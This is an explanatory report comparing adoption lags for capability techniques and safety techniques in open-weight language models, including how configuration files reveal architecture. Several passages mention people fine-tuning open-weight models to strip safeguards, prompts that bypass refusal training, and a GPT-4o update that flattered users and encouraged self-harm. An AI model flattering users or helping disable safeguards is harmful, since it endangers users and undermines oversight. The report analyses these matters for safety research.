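# How fast published capability techniques and published safety techniques enter open-weight AI models

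## The techniques compared and how they reach a released model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one fragment of a word after another. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned from its training data. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the term open-weight for any model whose weights the public can download. Developers of open-weight models often keep the training data and code private. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight families.

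Methods for building open-weight models are also public, mostly as papers with code. Developers adopt capability techniques mainly to make a model better, faster or cheaper, and safety techniques mainly to reduce harmful behaviour or misuse. This report tests the hypothesis that capability techniques enter open-weight models within weeks or months of publication, while safety techniques take years or are never adopted.

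### What a release contains

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with the usual contents, which Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described at length in *Llama 2*. Most of the download is the weights, which Meta published in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and in two versions of each size. The base model has only been pretrained and continues whatever text it receives. The chat model was trained further to follow instructions and converse. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but delayed its release because the team had not had time to red-team it enough (deliberately attack it to find faults).

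A model's weights are long arrays of numbers. To turn them into a working network, software first reads a configuration file, usually called config.json, which lists the number of layers, their width, the number of attention heads and similar settings. The weights also come with a tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments, or tokens, that the network processes. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits every number into single digits. Developers usually add a model card, a short document on the model's purpose, training and limits, and some also publish a technical report and code. Meta published both for Llama 2, along with a guide to responsible use. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also published the training data for their set of research models in *Deep Ignorance*.

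An outsider can rely on the configuration file more than on the model card. A wrong entry in the file will often stop the model from loading or turn its output to gibberish, so developers have to get it right, whereas the model still runs normally if its card leaves something out.

### From design to download

A developer starts by choosing an architecture, the layout of the network. Most current language models are variants of the transformer, a design built around an operation called attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, then mixes those tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match the query. The layer does this many times in parallel, and each copy is called a head.

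The developer has to settle most of this early, because pretraining is expensive. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Meta trained each Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens, and the whole family took 3.3 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do most of this work). Some developers finish with a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, on better or more specialised text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained on 500 billion tokens of general text and then on 50 billion tokens of more selective text.

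Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Meta began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and further training made the chat model more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly. The team repeated this process, collecting new comparisons as the chat model improved.

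After that, the developer releases the model. Anyone with the files can then fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with another model, and post the result for others to download. So a technique may reach users through someone other than the original developer.

### Three capability techniques

Rotary position embeddings, or RoPE, enter a model at the architecture stage. Attention needs a way to mark each token's position, and one common method was to add a position signal to each token at the input. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) instead rotates the query and key vectors through angles that grow with the token's position. If the query at position m rotates by mθ and the key at position n by nθ, position affects the match between them only through the difference, (m − n)θ. Tokens 5 and 8 therefore have the same positional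 relation as tokens 105 and 108. The vectors are split into many pairs of coordinates, each with its own θ. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

Grouped-query attention, or GQA, is also an architectural choice, and it saves memory. As a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, and this store grows with every new token. An older method, multi-query attention, shrank the store by making all the query heads share a single set of keys and values, but this sometimes reduced quality. *GQA* (Ainslie et al., 2023) instead divides the heads into groups, each sharing one set. With 64 query heads and eight sets, for instance, the store shrinks to an eighth of its full size. The paper also gives a recipe for converting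 an existing model with 5% of its original pretraining compute, so a developer can make this particular change late without starting again.

FlashAttention (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) is part of the software that trains and runs a model, and it does not change the model's design. Ordinary attention code writes a large table of query-key scores to the GPU's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention computes the table block by block in the chip's small, fast memory and never stores the whole table. In the paper's test on a GPT-2 model, memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the new method did somewhat more arithmetic. Its output matches that of ordinary attention up to rounding, so the finished weights show no obvious sign that it was used.

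### Five safety techniques

Pretraining data filtering is the earliest of these techniques to be applied. The developer removes hazardous text before pretraining so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text about biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. A developer who decides to filter after pretraining has to pretrain the model again.

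Refusal training happens during post-training, when the model trains on example answers, human preferences or both, chosen so that it declines harmful requests. Touvron and colleagues give a mild example from Llama 2, in which a user asks for a brutal insult with swearing and the model declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

Circuit breakers, another post-training method, target the model's internal representations rather than its wording. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that the representations behind a harmful answer break down once the model begins to produce it. They designed the method to counter prompts that get around refusal training.

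Tamper-resistant training is meant to defend against an attacker who retrains the model instead of searching for a prompt that bypasses its safeguards. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated such attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the safeguard would withstand them. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or circuit breaking.

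A safety classifier is a separate model that labels messages as harmful or harmless, and a developer can add one at release without changing the main model's weights. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a classifier of the same name that reads a user's prompt or a model's answer and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with the categories of harm that apply. Surrounding software can then block the message. Meta made the classifier by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model on part of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Training ran on one machine with eight GPUs and cost very little compared with pretraining, so cost alone would not explain slow uptake.

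### Why open-weight models are the place to look

Outsiders can examine the files of an open-weight model, whereas with a closed model they depend heavily on what the developer discloses. Anyone can read the configuration file to see how many sets of keys and values the network has, or send the model a thousand harmful requests and count the refusals. Many developers release open-weight models, and the release dates are public, so releases can be compared across developers and over time.

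Some of those dates fit the claim better than others. Ainslie and colleagues posted their GQA paper on 22 May 2023, and the larger Llama 2 models used the technique about two months later. RoPE fits less well. Su and colleagues posted their paper in April 2021, and Meta's first LLaMA models, which used RoPE in every layer, came out some 22 months later, in February 2023. But in *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) credited GPT-Neo, an earlier family of open models, as their inspiration for using RoPE, so the lag depends on whose adoption counts and what counts as adoption.

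The two sets of techniques also differ in age. As of October 2026, RoPE has had more than five years to spread, TAR (August 2024) a little over two, and the filtering method in *Deep Ignorance* about fourteen months. Fourteen months is too short to show that a method takes years to reach released models, let alone that it never will. A tally that ignored these differences in age would be biased towards the claim.

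Open weights also limit what a safety technique can do after a model's release. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, distinguishes safeguards inside the model from external ones, such as content filters, and notes that users can trivially disable the external ones. Safeguards inside the model are harder to disable, but users can still remove them by fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. This may be partly because, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, open-weight developers often adapt safeguards designed for closed models, where attackers can only send prompts.

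A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once it is released. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would keep working.

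Adoption is therefore less informative for safety techniques than for capability techniques. Users have no reason to remove a model's rotary embeddings, since the model wouldn't work properly without them, but a safety classifier can sit on the same download page for years while hardly anyone runs it. Counting releases can establish what developers shipped, but not how much protection remained in the copies people used, which is a large part of what matters for safety techniques.

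### Where the two classes overlap

Some methods serve both capability and safety, and RLHF is the hardest to classify. Touvron and colleagues wrote in the Llama 2 paper that fine-tuning to human preferences "greatly enhances" both the usability and the safety of commercial chat models. A company might adopt RLHF to sell a more pleasant assistant and also get refusals, or adopt it for the refusals and also get a more pleasant assistant. Both purposes use the same loop of comparisons and further training, and the finished model does not show which one mattered more to the company.

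Data filtering can also serve either capability or safety. To improve the first LLaMA, Meta's team removed low-quality web pages and used a classifier to keep pages that resembled the references cited in Wikipedia. A filter for hazardous biology can work in much the same way, with a classifier scoring documents and software discarding some of them. When Casper and colleagues reviewed developers' documents for signs of data curation, they left out curation for quality. Counting every filter would credit developers with a good deal more safety work.

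Safety tools and safety training can also use capability techniques. Llama Guard is built on Llama 2, so it has rotary embeddings, and FlashAttention can speed up refusal training just as it can any other transformer training.

The definitions at the start sort techniques by main purpose, which works well enough for most of these cases but doesn't settle RLHF. How RLHF is classified could change the result of the whole comparison. If it counts as a safety technique, then a major open-weight family already had at least one safety technique in 2023. If it counts as a capability technique, the safety side consists mostly of newer and more specialised defences, and the gap between the two classes will look wider because of that classification alone.

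## What counts as adopting a technique, and how a lag is calculated

An adoption lag is the adoption date minus the publication date. Both dates can be uncertain, because a method may appear in a preprint years before it appears in a journal, and a model may use a method that its developer worked out before the paper existed. Deciding what counts as adoption is harder still, because the word fits a part of a network's design much better than a tendency to refuse, which training can make stronger or weaker.

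### Present or absent

An outsider can usually tell whether a model uses grouped-query attention by counting its sets of keys and values. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B has 128 query heads but eight sets of keys and values, and its weights fit only that layout.

The count also shows that the technique saves memory. Sixteen query heads share each set, so the store of keys and values shrinks to a sixteenth of its size. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that this cuts the store from 4 gigabytes to 250 megabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. People who fine-tune Falcon-40B in the ordinary way also get the eight sets, whether or not they know what GQA is.

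Some cases are borderline even here. The Falcon team gave each of its models as many sets of keys and values as there were GPUs sharing the work of each layer. The models with 40 and 180 billion parameters therefore have eight sets, and the 7-billion-parameter model has one. *GQA* defines the technique as using more than one set but fewer sets than query heads, so the smallest Falcon doesn't count, even though it was designed by the same rule. Readers may disagree with that classification, but they can still agree on how many sets each model has.

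### A ladder for safety techniques

No single entry in a file settles the matter for refusal training. A developer can do a little of it or a lot, and can do it well or badly. It helps to separate six claims that the word "adopted" runs together:

1. A document from the developer mentions the technique.
2. The developer applied some version of it.
3. The developer applied the published method.
4. The developer applied it to its flagship model, and not only to a research variant.
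5. The technique works when someone tests the model.
6. The technique is still in place in the copies people use.

Mentioning a technique is weak evidence of adopting it, and sometimes no evidence. Almazrouei and colleagues mention alignment, the usual word for training a model to behave as people want, but leave it "to future works". A keyword search could wrongly count that sentence as adoption.

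Llama 2-Chat clearly had some version of refusal training. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to imitate. After a few thousand of these, Touvron and colleagues switched to RLHF, with a separate reward model (a model trained to predict people's preferences) for safety. They finished with context distillation, which meant putting a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a prompt, collecting the answers, and training the model to answer that way without the line. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote a scam email asking for $10,000 before safety RLHF and declined to afterwards.

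It is less clear whether Meta applied the published method. Its reward models started from a formula that Ouyang and colleagues had published in 2022. Call the score of the answer people preferred r₁ and the score of the answer they rejected r₂. Training then minimises

−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. Meta subtracted a margin m, which was larger when annotators felt more strongly:

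−log σ(r₁ − r₂ − m).

It also added a term for safety, and the share of unsafe answers that the safety reward model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Because this change improved the safeguard, it would be odd to say that Meta didn't use the published method. Meta also made a change when it tested GQA, widening the network's other layers by a factor of 1.3 to make up for the parameters that sharing removes, and everyone still calls the result GQA.

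The flagship condition can be hard to check because models released together may be trained differently. Meta released base and chat versions of Llama 2 together, but only the chat versions had safety training, so "Llama 2 has refusal training" is false of the base versions. Meta had left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly because it expected later safety tuning to need fewer examples that way, and it warned users to deploy the base models only after significant safety tuning. The chat models also differed from one another. For part of RLHF, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one and trained on it. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated those answers, and the smaller ones were trained on the selected answers.

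Research variants are easier to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models to study filtering, and few people would call them flagships. If research variants counted as adoption, the lag for their method would be zero, because they released the models with the paper.

Judging whether a technique is effective requires a test and a pass mark. Meta's raters judged answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and Touvron and colleagues caution that the content standards probably favour Llama 2-Chat. They also tested safety only in English. If a model refuses 95% of plainly harmful requests but 40% of the same requests disguised as fiction, whether its refusal training "works" depends on which figure one uses and where one sets the pass mark. The answer can also change after release, since a new way of wording requests can lower the second figure even if the weights stay the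 same.

The last rung concerns many copies of a model, some of which may keep a safeguard while others lose it. Some people fine-tune a model to disable its safeguards, but Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also bring out harmful behaviour. They expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, which leaves developers trying to make removing them onerous. A safeguard may therefore be present in every copy on release day but in a smaller share a year later. Nobody has a good measure of that share because the use of open-weight models is hard to track.

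Holding the two classes to different standards would bias the comparison. If GQA counts as adopted once it appears in a configuration file, but refusal training has to survive in the copies people use, the definition favours capability techniques. If a mention of refusal training is enough, the definition favours safety techniques. The closest equivalent to an entry in a configuration file is a recognisable version of the safety technique, applied to the flagship model. Whether the technique works and whether it survives should be assessed separately.

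### Choosing the dates

Researchers who study how ideas spread often avoid the problem by counting citations. In *Innovation adoption*, Zhai, Ding and Zhang (2021) traced seven well-known algorithms this way, treating each citation as an adoption and each author of the citing paper as an adopter. For support vector machines, a method for sorting data into classes, they measured lags from a 1998 tutorial instead of the 1992 original, because later researchers tended to cite the tutorial. That choice was reasonable, but it made each lag for this method six years shorter.

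Citations are a poor way to date the adoption of techniques in language models, because papers also cite techniques that their models don't use. The Llama 2 paper cites multi-query attention, but Meta trained a 30-billion-parameter test model with it, compared it with GQA and rejected it for the final models. The Falcon paper cites SwiGLU, a popular change to the layers between attention layers, but says the team left it out to save memory.

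A lag can be counted from a blog post, a preprint, a code release, or a conference or journal paper, and the choice can change the result greatly, as it does for rotary embeddings. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 techniques used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and dates rotary embeddings to 3 February 2021. That is more than two months before the preprint appeared, perhaps because of some earlier announcement. The paper's reference list gives the journal version, from February 2024. The lag to the first LLaMA, released in February 2023, is nearly 25 months from Barnett's date, 22 months from the preprint and about minus 12 months from the journal version.

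A lag is usually best measured from the preprint's release. Preprints are publicly dated and detailed enough for others to build the method, and developers don't wait for journals. The code release date may be better for something like FlashAttention, which a developer is more likely to install than to rewrite. The same rule has to apply to capability and safety techniques. Dating capability techniques from their conferences and safety techniques from their preprints could create a false gap of several months.

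A lag's end date can be defined in three ways, each with weaknesses. The first open-weight model to use a technique may be obscure, and someone is likely to try any given idea sooner in a year with ten times as many releases. The first widely used model is more meaningful, but this requires a definition of "widely used". The date when half of new releases use the technique describes general practice better than any single model can, but it requires a list of releases and a rule for counting fine-tuned copies. If every upload counts, copies of a single popular model with GQA can add thousands of "adoptions" by people who never chose the technique. Some techniques will also not have reached half of releases when observation ends, so their lags are censored, meaning they are known only to be longer than the time observed.

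### The lag for grouped-query attention

Ainslie and colleagues posted the GQA preprint on 22 May 2023 and Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, so the lag is 57 days.

That figure applies to only one of the Llama 2 models Meta released. Touvron and colleagues used GQA in the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models and ordinary attention in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but held back the 34-billion-parameter model. If every size in the family has to use GQA, Llama 2 doesn't qualify, and the earliest candidate is the next generation, Llama 3, released in April 2024. Barnett lists GQA among Llama 3's techniques without saying which sizes used it, so the lag under this rule is at least about eleven months.

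Llama 2 wasn't the first open-weight model with GQA either. *Falcon-40B*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's database of models, gives a release date of 25 May 2023, three days after the preprint. On 31 May, the Technology Innovation Institute announced in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) that companies and researchers could use the model without paying royalties. If adoption required free commercial use, the lag would be nine days. But 25 May is the better date, because a model counts as open-weight once the public can download its weights.

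Counting from the conference date makes most of these lags negative. The proceedings date *GQA* to December 2023 without giving a day, so by this measure Llama 2 came out between 136 and 166 days before publication.

| Adoption event | Lag from the preprint (22 May 2023) | Lag from the conference (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the Falcon models begins (December 2022) | about −5 months | about −12 months |
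| Release of Falcon-40B (25 May 2023) | 3 days | −190 to −220 days |
| Release of Llama 2, with GQA in one released size of three (18 July 2023) | 57 days | −136 to −166 days |
| Earliest release in which every Llama size could have GQA (April 2024) | about 11 months | about 4 months |

Meta almost certainly settled on GQA before the preprint appeared on 22 May, because the 57 days between the preprint and the model's release were too few for the work involved. Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours, or about 36 days on 2,000 GPUs running without a break. Before choosing GQA for it, Meta had trained smaller test models with ordinary, multi-query and grouped-query attention. The team also collected human preferences in 14 weekly batches, which alone took longer than 57 days, although the early batches need not have involved the largest model. Someone at Meta may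 have seen the work early, or the team may have arrived at GQA from multi-query attention and credited Ainslie and colleagues afterwards. The Llama 2 paper doesn't explain how the team came to use it.

The lag from publication to release is a poor guide to how fast a developer reacts. Zhai and colleagues summarise a standard account of how innovations spread, in which an adopter passes through knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation. Release comes after implementation, which for an architectural change includes all of pretraining. But a developer can add a safety classifier in the last weeks before release. If both kinds of technique showed a six-month lag, the developer would have had to decide on the architectural one much sooner after publication.

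### Who invented it, and who adopted it

The Falcon team didn't adopt GQA from the preprint. Training of the Falcon models began in December 2022, and Almazrouei and colleagues present the design, which they call multigroup attention, as their own proposal. They note that Ainslie and colleagues proposed the same change while Falcon was in development. Ainslie and colleagues wanted most of the speed of multi-query attention without its loss of quality, while the Falcon team wanted to avoid sharing one set of keys and values across GPUs. Ainslie and colleagues also acknowledge that Rabe developed the method independently and published code.

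Hardware may be a better explanation for the coincidence than groups reading each other's papers. Meta planned to run its largest models on machines with eight GPUs, where eight sets of keys and values divide evenly but a single set is awkward to split. The Falcon team chose eight sets for a similar reason. When several groups face the same bottleneck, they can reach the same solution within months of each other, so the gap between one group's paper and another's release is weak evidence of how knowledge spreads.

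Developers don't always credit the same paper for a technique. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), on a later model from the same institute, attributes GQA to Shazeer's 2019 paper, which introduced multi-query attention. Using that paper's date as the start would change Falcon-40B's lag from three days to more than three years. Almazrouei and colleagues describe Llama 2 as having adopted multi-query attention, although Meta says it chose GQA instead. These papers treat the two methods as one family, which is defensible, but a dataset built from their citations would confuse the two.

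When an organisation adopts a technique it invented, the lag can be zero because it published the technique and the model together. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 techniques he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. One was a form of multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead. DeepSeek described its version in the same report that introduced the model, so the lag is zero. Another team had published a form of multi-token prediction on 30 April 2024, about eight months before that report. A lag of eight months is also correct, but it measures the adoption of the general idea rather than of DeepSeek's version.

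Lags for safety techniques can also look misleadingly short when the adopter invented the technique. Meta developed Llama Guard, so Meta's own use of it is little evidence of whether other organisations adopt published safety techniques. For both classes, the date of first adoption by an organisation that had no part in the invention is more informative. Using that date would remove some of the shortest capability lags, including the lag for any technique that a developer kept private until its own model was ready.

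### The same calculation for refusal training

Llama 2-Chat came out on the same day as the Llama 2 base models, so the end date for refusal training is also 18 July 2023, at least for a version applied to a flagship model. The start date is harder to set because refusal training, unlike GQA, has no founding paper.

Barnett credits RLHF to a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to write better summaries. Counting from 2020 gives Llama 2 a lag of two and a half to three and a half years, depending on the month, but summarising has nothing to do with refusing. Context distillation dates from 2021, which gives a lag of one and a half to two and a half years, though Meta used it only as a finishing step. The reward formula from Ouyang and colleagues appeared in 2022, as did a set of 43,966 comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged which of two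 answers was less harmful. Meta trained its safety reward model partly on those comparisons, so 2022 is the best starting date, and the lag is half a year to a year and a half. Meta's exact recipe, with its margin and its extra safety term, first appeared in the Llama 2 paper itself, which gives a lag of zero.

Refusal training's lag of half a year or more looks slow next to GQA's 57 days, as the hypothesis predicts, but only if both lags start from the technique's nearest published form. If both start from the root idea, GQA goes back to multi-query attention in 2019 and took at least three and a half years to reach Llama 2, while refusal training goes back to RLHF in 2020 and took at most that long, so refusal training was faster. If both start from the exact version in Llama 2, both lags are zero. The nearest published form is the most sensible starting point because it is what a developer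 could actually have used. But identifying it for refusal training required judging which of several papers mattered most, and another researcher could reasonably have chosen differently.

The end date is also somewhat uncertain. Llama 2-Chat may not have been the first open-weight model with refusal training. An earlier chat model trained on a closed assistant's answers could have learned refusals even if its developer didn't intend it. Counting such a model would shorten the lag, but would credit the developer with a decision it didn't make. If adoption required proof that refusals work, the end date would be later, when someone ran a test that the reader trusts. If it required the safeguard to survive in the copies people use, there would be no single end date, because some copies have kept it since July 2023 and others have lost it.

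## What model files show about rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention and other components

A configuration file is the best evidence of when an architectural technique reached released models, because software builds the network from it. But the file rarely names techniques, so readers have to infer most of them from numbers, and some obvious inferences are wrong.

### Reading a configuration file

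The file is a list of entries, each with a name and a value. The names differ between model families, but many developers follow the conventions of Transformers, a Hugging Face library commonly used to load open-weight models.

| Entry | What it usually shows |
|---|---|
| `num_attention_heads` and `num_key_value_heads` | Equal numbers mean ordinary attention. Fewer key-value heads mean GQA, and a single one means multi-query attention. |
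| `rope_theta` | The model has rotary embeddings. The value sets how slowly the slowest coordinates rotate. |
| `hidden_act` | The activation function. The value `silu` usually points to SwiGLU. |
| `rms_norm_eps` | The model normalises with RMSNorm. |
| `kv_lora_rank` | The model has latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. |

IBM released Granite 4.1 30B in April 2026. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), an online catalogue of model designs, lists it with 64 layers, a width of 4,096, 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Because it has fewer key-value heads than query heads, the model uses grouped-query attention (GQA), with four query heads sharing each set of keys and values.

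The same numbers give the size of the KV cache, which stores keys and values. Each head handles 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 numbers. For every token, a layer stores one key and one value for each of the 8 sets, which makes 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. At two bytes each, that is 4 kibibytes (KiB) per layer, or 256 KiB across the 64 layers, the same figure as in Raschka's entry. With 32 sets, the cache would take four times as much, 1,024 KiB per token. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, GQA reduces the cache from 128 gibibytes to 32.

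If this reading is correct, the weight matrix that computes Granite's queries should produce 4,096 numbers, and the one that computes its keys only 8 × 128 = 1,024.

RMSNorm and SwiGLU also leave traces in both places. Normalisation keeps the numbers that pass between layers at a steady scale. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a list of numbers and then divides by their spread. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. It replaces each number xᵢ in a list of d numbers with

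gᵢ xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε),

where gᵢ is a learned weight and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The entry `rms_norm_eps` holds ε.

SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention layers. A standard feed-forward layer has two matrices with a simple function between them. SwiGLU adds a third matrix, so that the layer computes

W₂(SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x).

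Here SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues set this layer's inner width to two-thirds of the usual four times the model's width, so its three matrices have exactly as many parameters as two of the standard size. An unusual inner width therefore suggests SwiGLU, but a third matrix in the weights is much stronger evidence.

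### Where the file misleads

An entry can be missing because the software has a default for it. If a Llama-style file has no `num_key_value_heads`, Transformers uses as many key-value heads as query heads, so the model has ordinary attention. If such a file has no `rope_theta`, the model still uses rotary embeddings, with a default value of 10,000. Searching for an entry by name also produces false positives. The file for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has a `num_key_value_heads` entry, but its value is 32, the same as the number of query heads, so the model doesn't use GQA.

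Some entries describe a feature that the developer has switched off. The files for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B include a window size for sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent part of the text. The window size has no effect because `use_sliding_window` is set to false.

DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which rebuilds its 128 sets of keys and values from a much smaller stored vector. Its file accurately lists 128 attention heads and 128 key-value heads, but equal counts normally indicate ordinary attention. The compression appears in a separate entry, a `kv_lora_rank` of 512. A script that compared only the two head counts would put DeepSeek-V3 in the category with the largest caches, even though it is one of the best-known models with a compressed cache.

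The arithmetic for Granite also assumes that all layers are alike, which is less and less true of new models. Domyn Edge, a 3.93-billion-parameter model, has a width of 2,560 and 32 query heads, so the same division gives heads of 80 numbers. But according to Raschka, its heads have 64 numbers in the layers that attend to nearby text and 256 in the layers that attend to the whole text. The file for ZAYA1-8B has 80 layer entries, but only 40 are attention layers. Nanbeige 4.2 3B stores 22 layers and runs them twice, so its cache is as large as that of a 44-layer model.

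Some developers ship their own code with the weights, and someone has to read that code to know what the configuration entries mean. Other code changes don't show up in the model files. Chen and colleagues rewrote RoPE's splitting and merging of vectors as matrix operations, which run faster on the AI chips they tested. Their version is mathematically equivalent to the original, so a developer could switch to it without changing the weights or configuration entries.

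### Why a model trained with rotary embeddings needs them

Suppose one token, x, is at position m and another, y, is at position n. An attention layer turns x into a query by multiplying it by a learned matrix, W_q, and turns y into a key with another, W_k. RoPE then rotates the query by R_m and the key by R_n. The match score between them is the dot product

(R_m W_q x) · (R_n W_k y) = (W_q x) · (R_{n−m} W_k y).

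Training adjusts W_q and W_k to produce scores that include R_{n−m}, the rotation for the distance between the tokens. Removing the rotation changes the score to (W_q x) · (W_k y), which matches the original only when the distance is zero. Building the rotation into W_q or W_k can't repair the model, because those matrices are the same at every position and the rotation varies with distance.

For example, if a single pair of coordinates turns by 1 radian per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, their score is the cosine of the distance between them in tokens. The score is 0.54 at a distance of one token and −0.99 at three. Without the rotation, it is 1 at every distance, so a head that had learned to give little weight to a token three places back would now give it as much weight as any other.

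A real head has many such pairs. In a head with 128 coordinates and the default setting of 10,000, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns by 1 radian per token. The slowest turns by about 0.0001 radians per token and takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn. The fast pairs help a model tell neighbouring words apart, and the slow ones carry information over long distances.

Developers often change the rotation speeds after pretraining so that the model can handle longer texts, which requires a little more training. Barnett lists this adjustment as a separate technique, dated 27 September 2023. Meta released Llama 3, which uses it, less than seven months later. The researchers who proposed the adjustment also worked at Meta, so this short lag was within one company.

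### Rotary embeddings from a blog post to LLaMA

Jianlin Su worked out RoPE on his Chinese-language blog before he and his colleagues wrote the preprint. His series *Transformer Upgrade Road* (Su, 2021) began on 8 March 2021 with a reanalysis of an older way of encoding position, and its second part presented RoPE. That part was online by 18 April and the preprint followed on 20 April, so the method had been public for at most about six weeks by then. Barnett's earlier date of 3 February probably belongs to another of Su's posts, a general one on position encoding. The choice of date can double a lag of two months, though it hardly affects a lag of two years.

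On the day the preprint appeared, EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that builds open models, published a long explanation in English titled *Rotary Embeddings*. It wrote that RoPE had already attracted wide interest among Chinese researchers and that the group wanted to bring the method to a wider audience. By then, EleutherAI had added RoPE to four codebases, including two that it would use to train large models.

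EleutherAI had tested the method too. In their preprint's abstract, Su and colleagues describe tests on classifying long texts, not generating text. EleutherAI trained GPT-style models of about 125 million parameters that differed only in how they encoded position. The prediction error was 2.809 with the encoding used in GPT-3, 2.801 with another common method and 2.759 with RoPE. In models with about 1.4 billion parameters, the three figures were 2.240, 2.223 and 2.173. Training with RoPE also reached a given error about 30% faster than with GPT-3's method, although RoPE slowed the model by 1–3%. Developers who read the post had working code and evidence from models of a useful size.

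EleutherAI's contributors released GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open-weight model with RoPE, in June 2021, about two months after the preprint. Pretraining a model of that size took weeks, so the team must have chosen RoPE around the time the preprint appeared, quite possibly from the blog posts alone. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* applied RoPE to speech recognition by July 2021. EleutherAI's larger GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, about ten months after the preprint.

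Meta's LLaMA came a year after that. Touvron and colleagues credit "GPTNeo" for RoPE, but the GPT-Neo models that EleutherAI released in March 2021 used an older position encoding. The LLaMA paper cites the same 2022 publication for both GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, so it most likely means GPT-NeoX. A later EleutherAI post names GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, PaLM and LLaMA among the models that popularised RoPE. The post also dates Su's work to 2020, and a dataset using that date would overstate every RoPE lag by several months.

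Some newer models use RoPE in only some layers or not at all. In 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with a learned position signal instead. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has no position encoding in its attention layers, and Meta's Muse Glimmer has RoPE only in the layers that attend to nearby text. The date a developer first adopted a technique therefore doesn't show whether it dropped all or part of that technique in its next generation of models.

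### Three lags to LLaMA

LLaMA combined RoPE with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, and many later models copied the combination. By Barnett's publication dates, LLaMA's release in February 2023 came about 40 months after RMSNorm was published, 36 after SwiGLU and 25 after RoPE. Measuring to earlier adopters instead shortens all three lags, but by very different amounts.

| Technique | Published | Lag to LLaMA | Earlier adopter | Lag to earlier adopter |
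|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 16 October 2019 | 40 months | T5 (October 2019) | days |
| SwiGLU | 12 February 2020 | 36 months | PaLM (April 2022, closed) | about 26 months |
| RoPE, from Barnett's date | 3 February 2021 | 25 months | GPT-J (June 2021) | about 4 months |
| RoPE, from the preprint | 20 April 2021 | 22 months | GPT-J (June 2021) | about 2 months |

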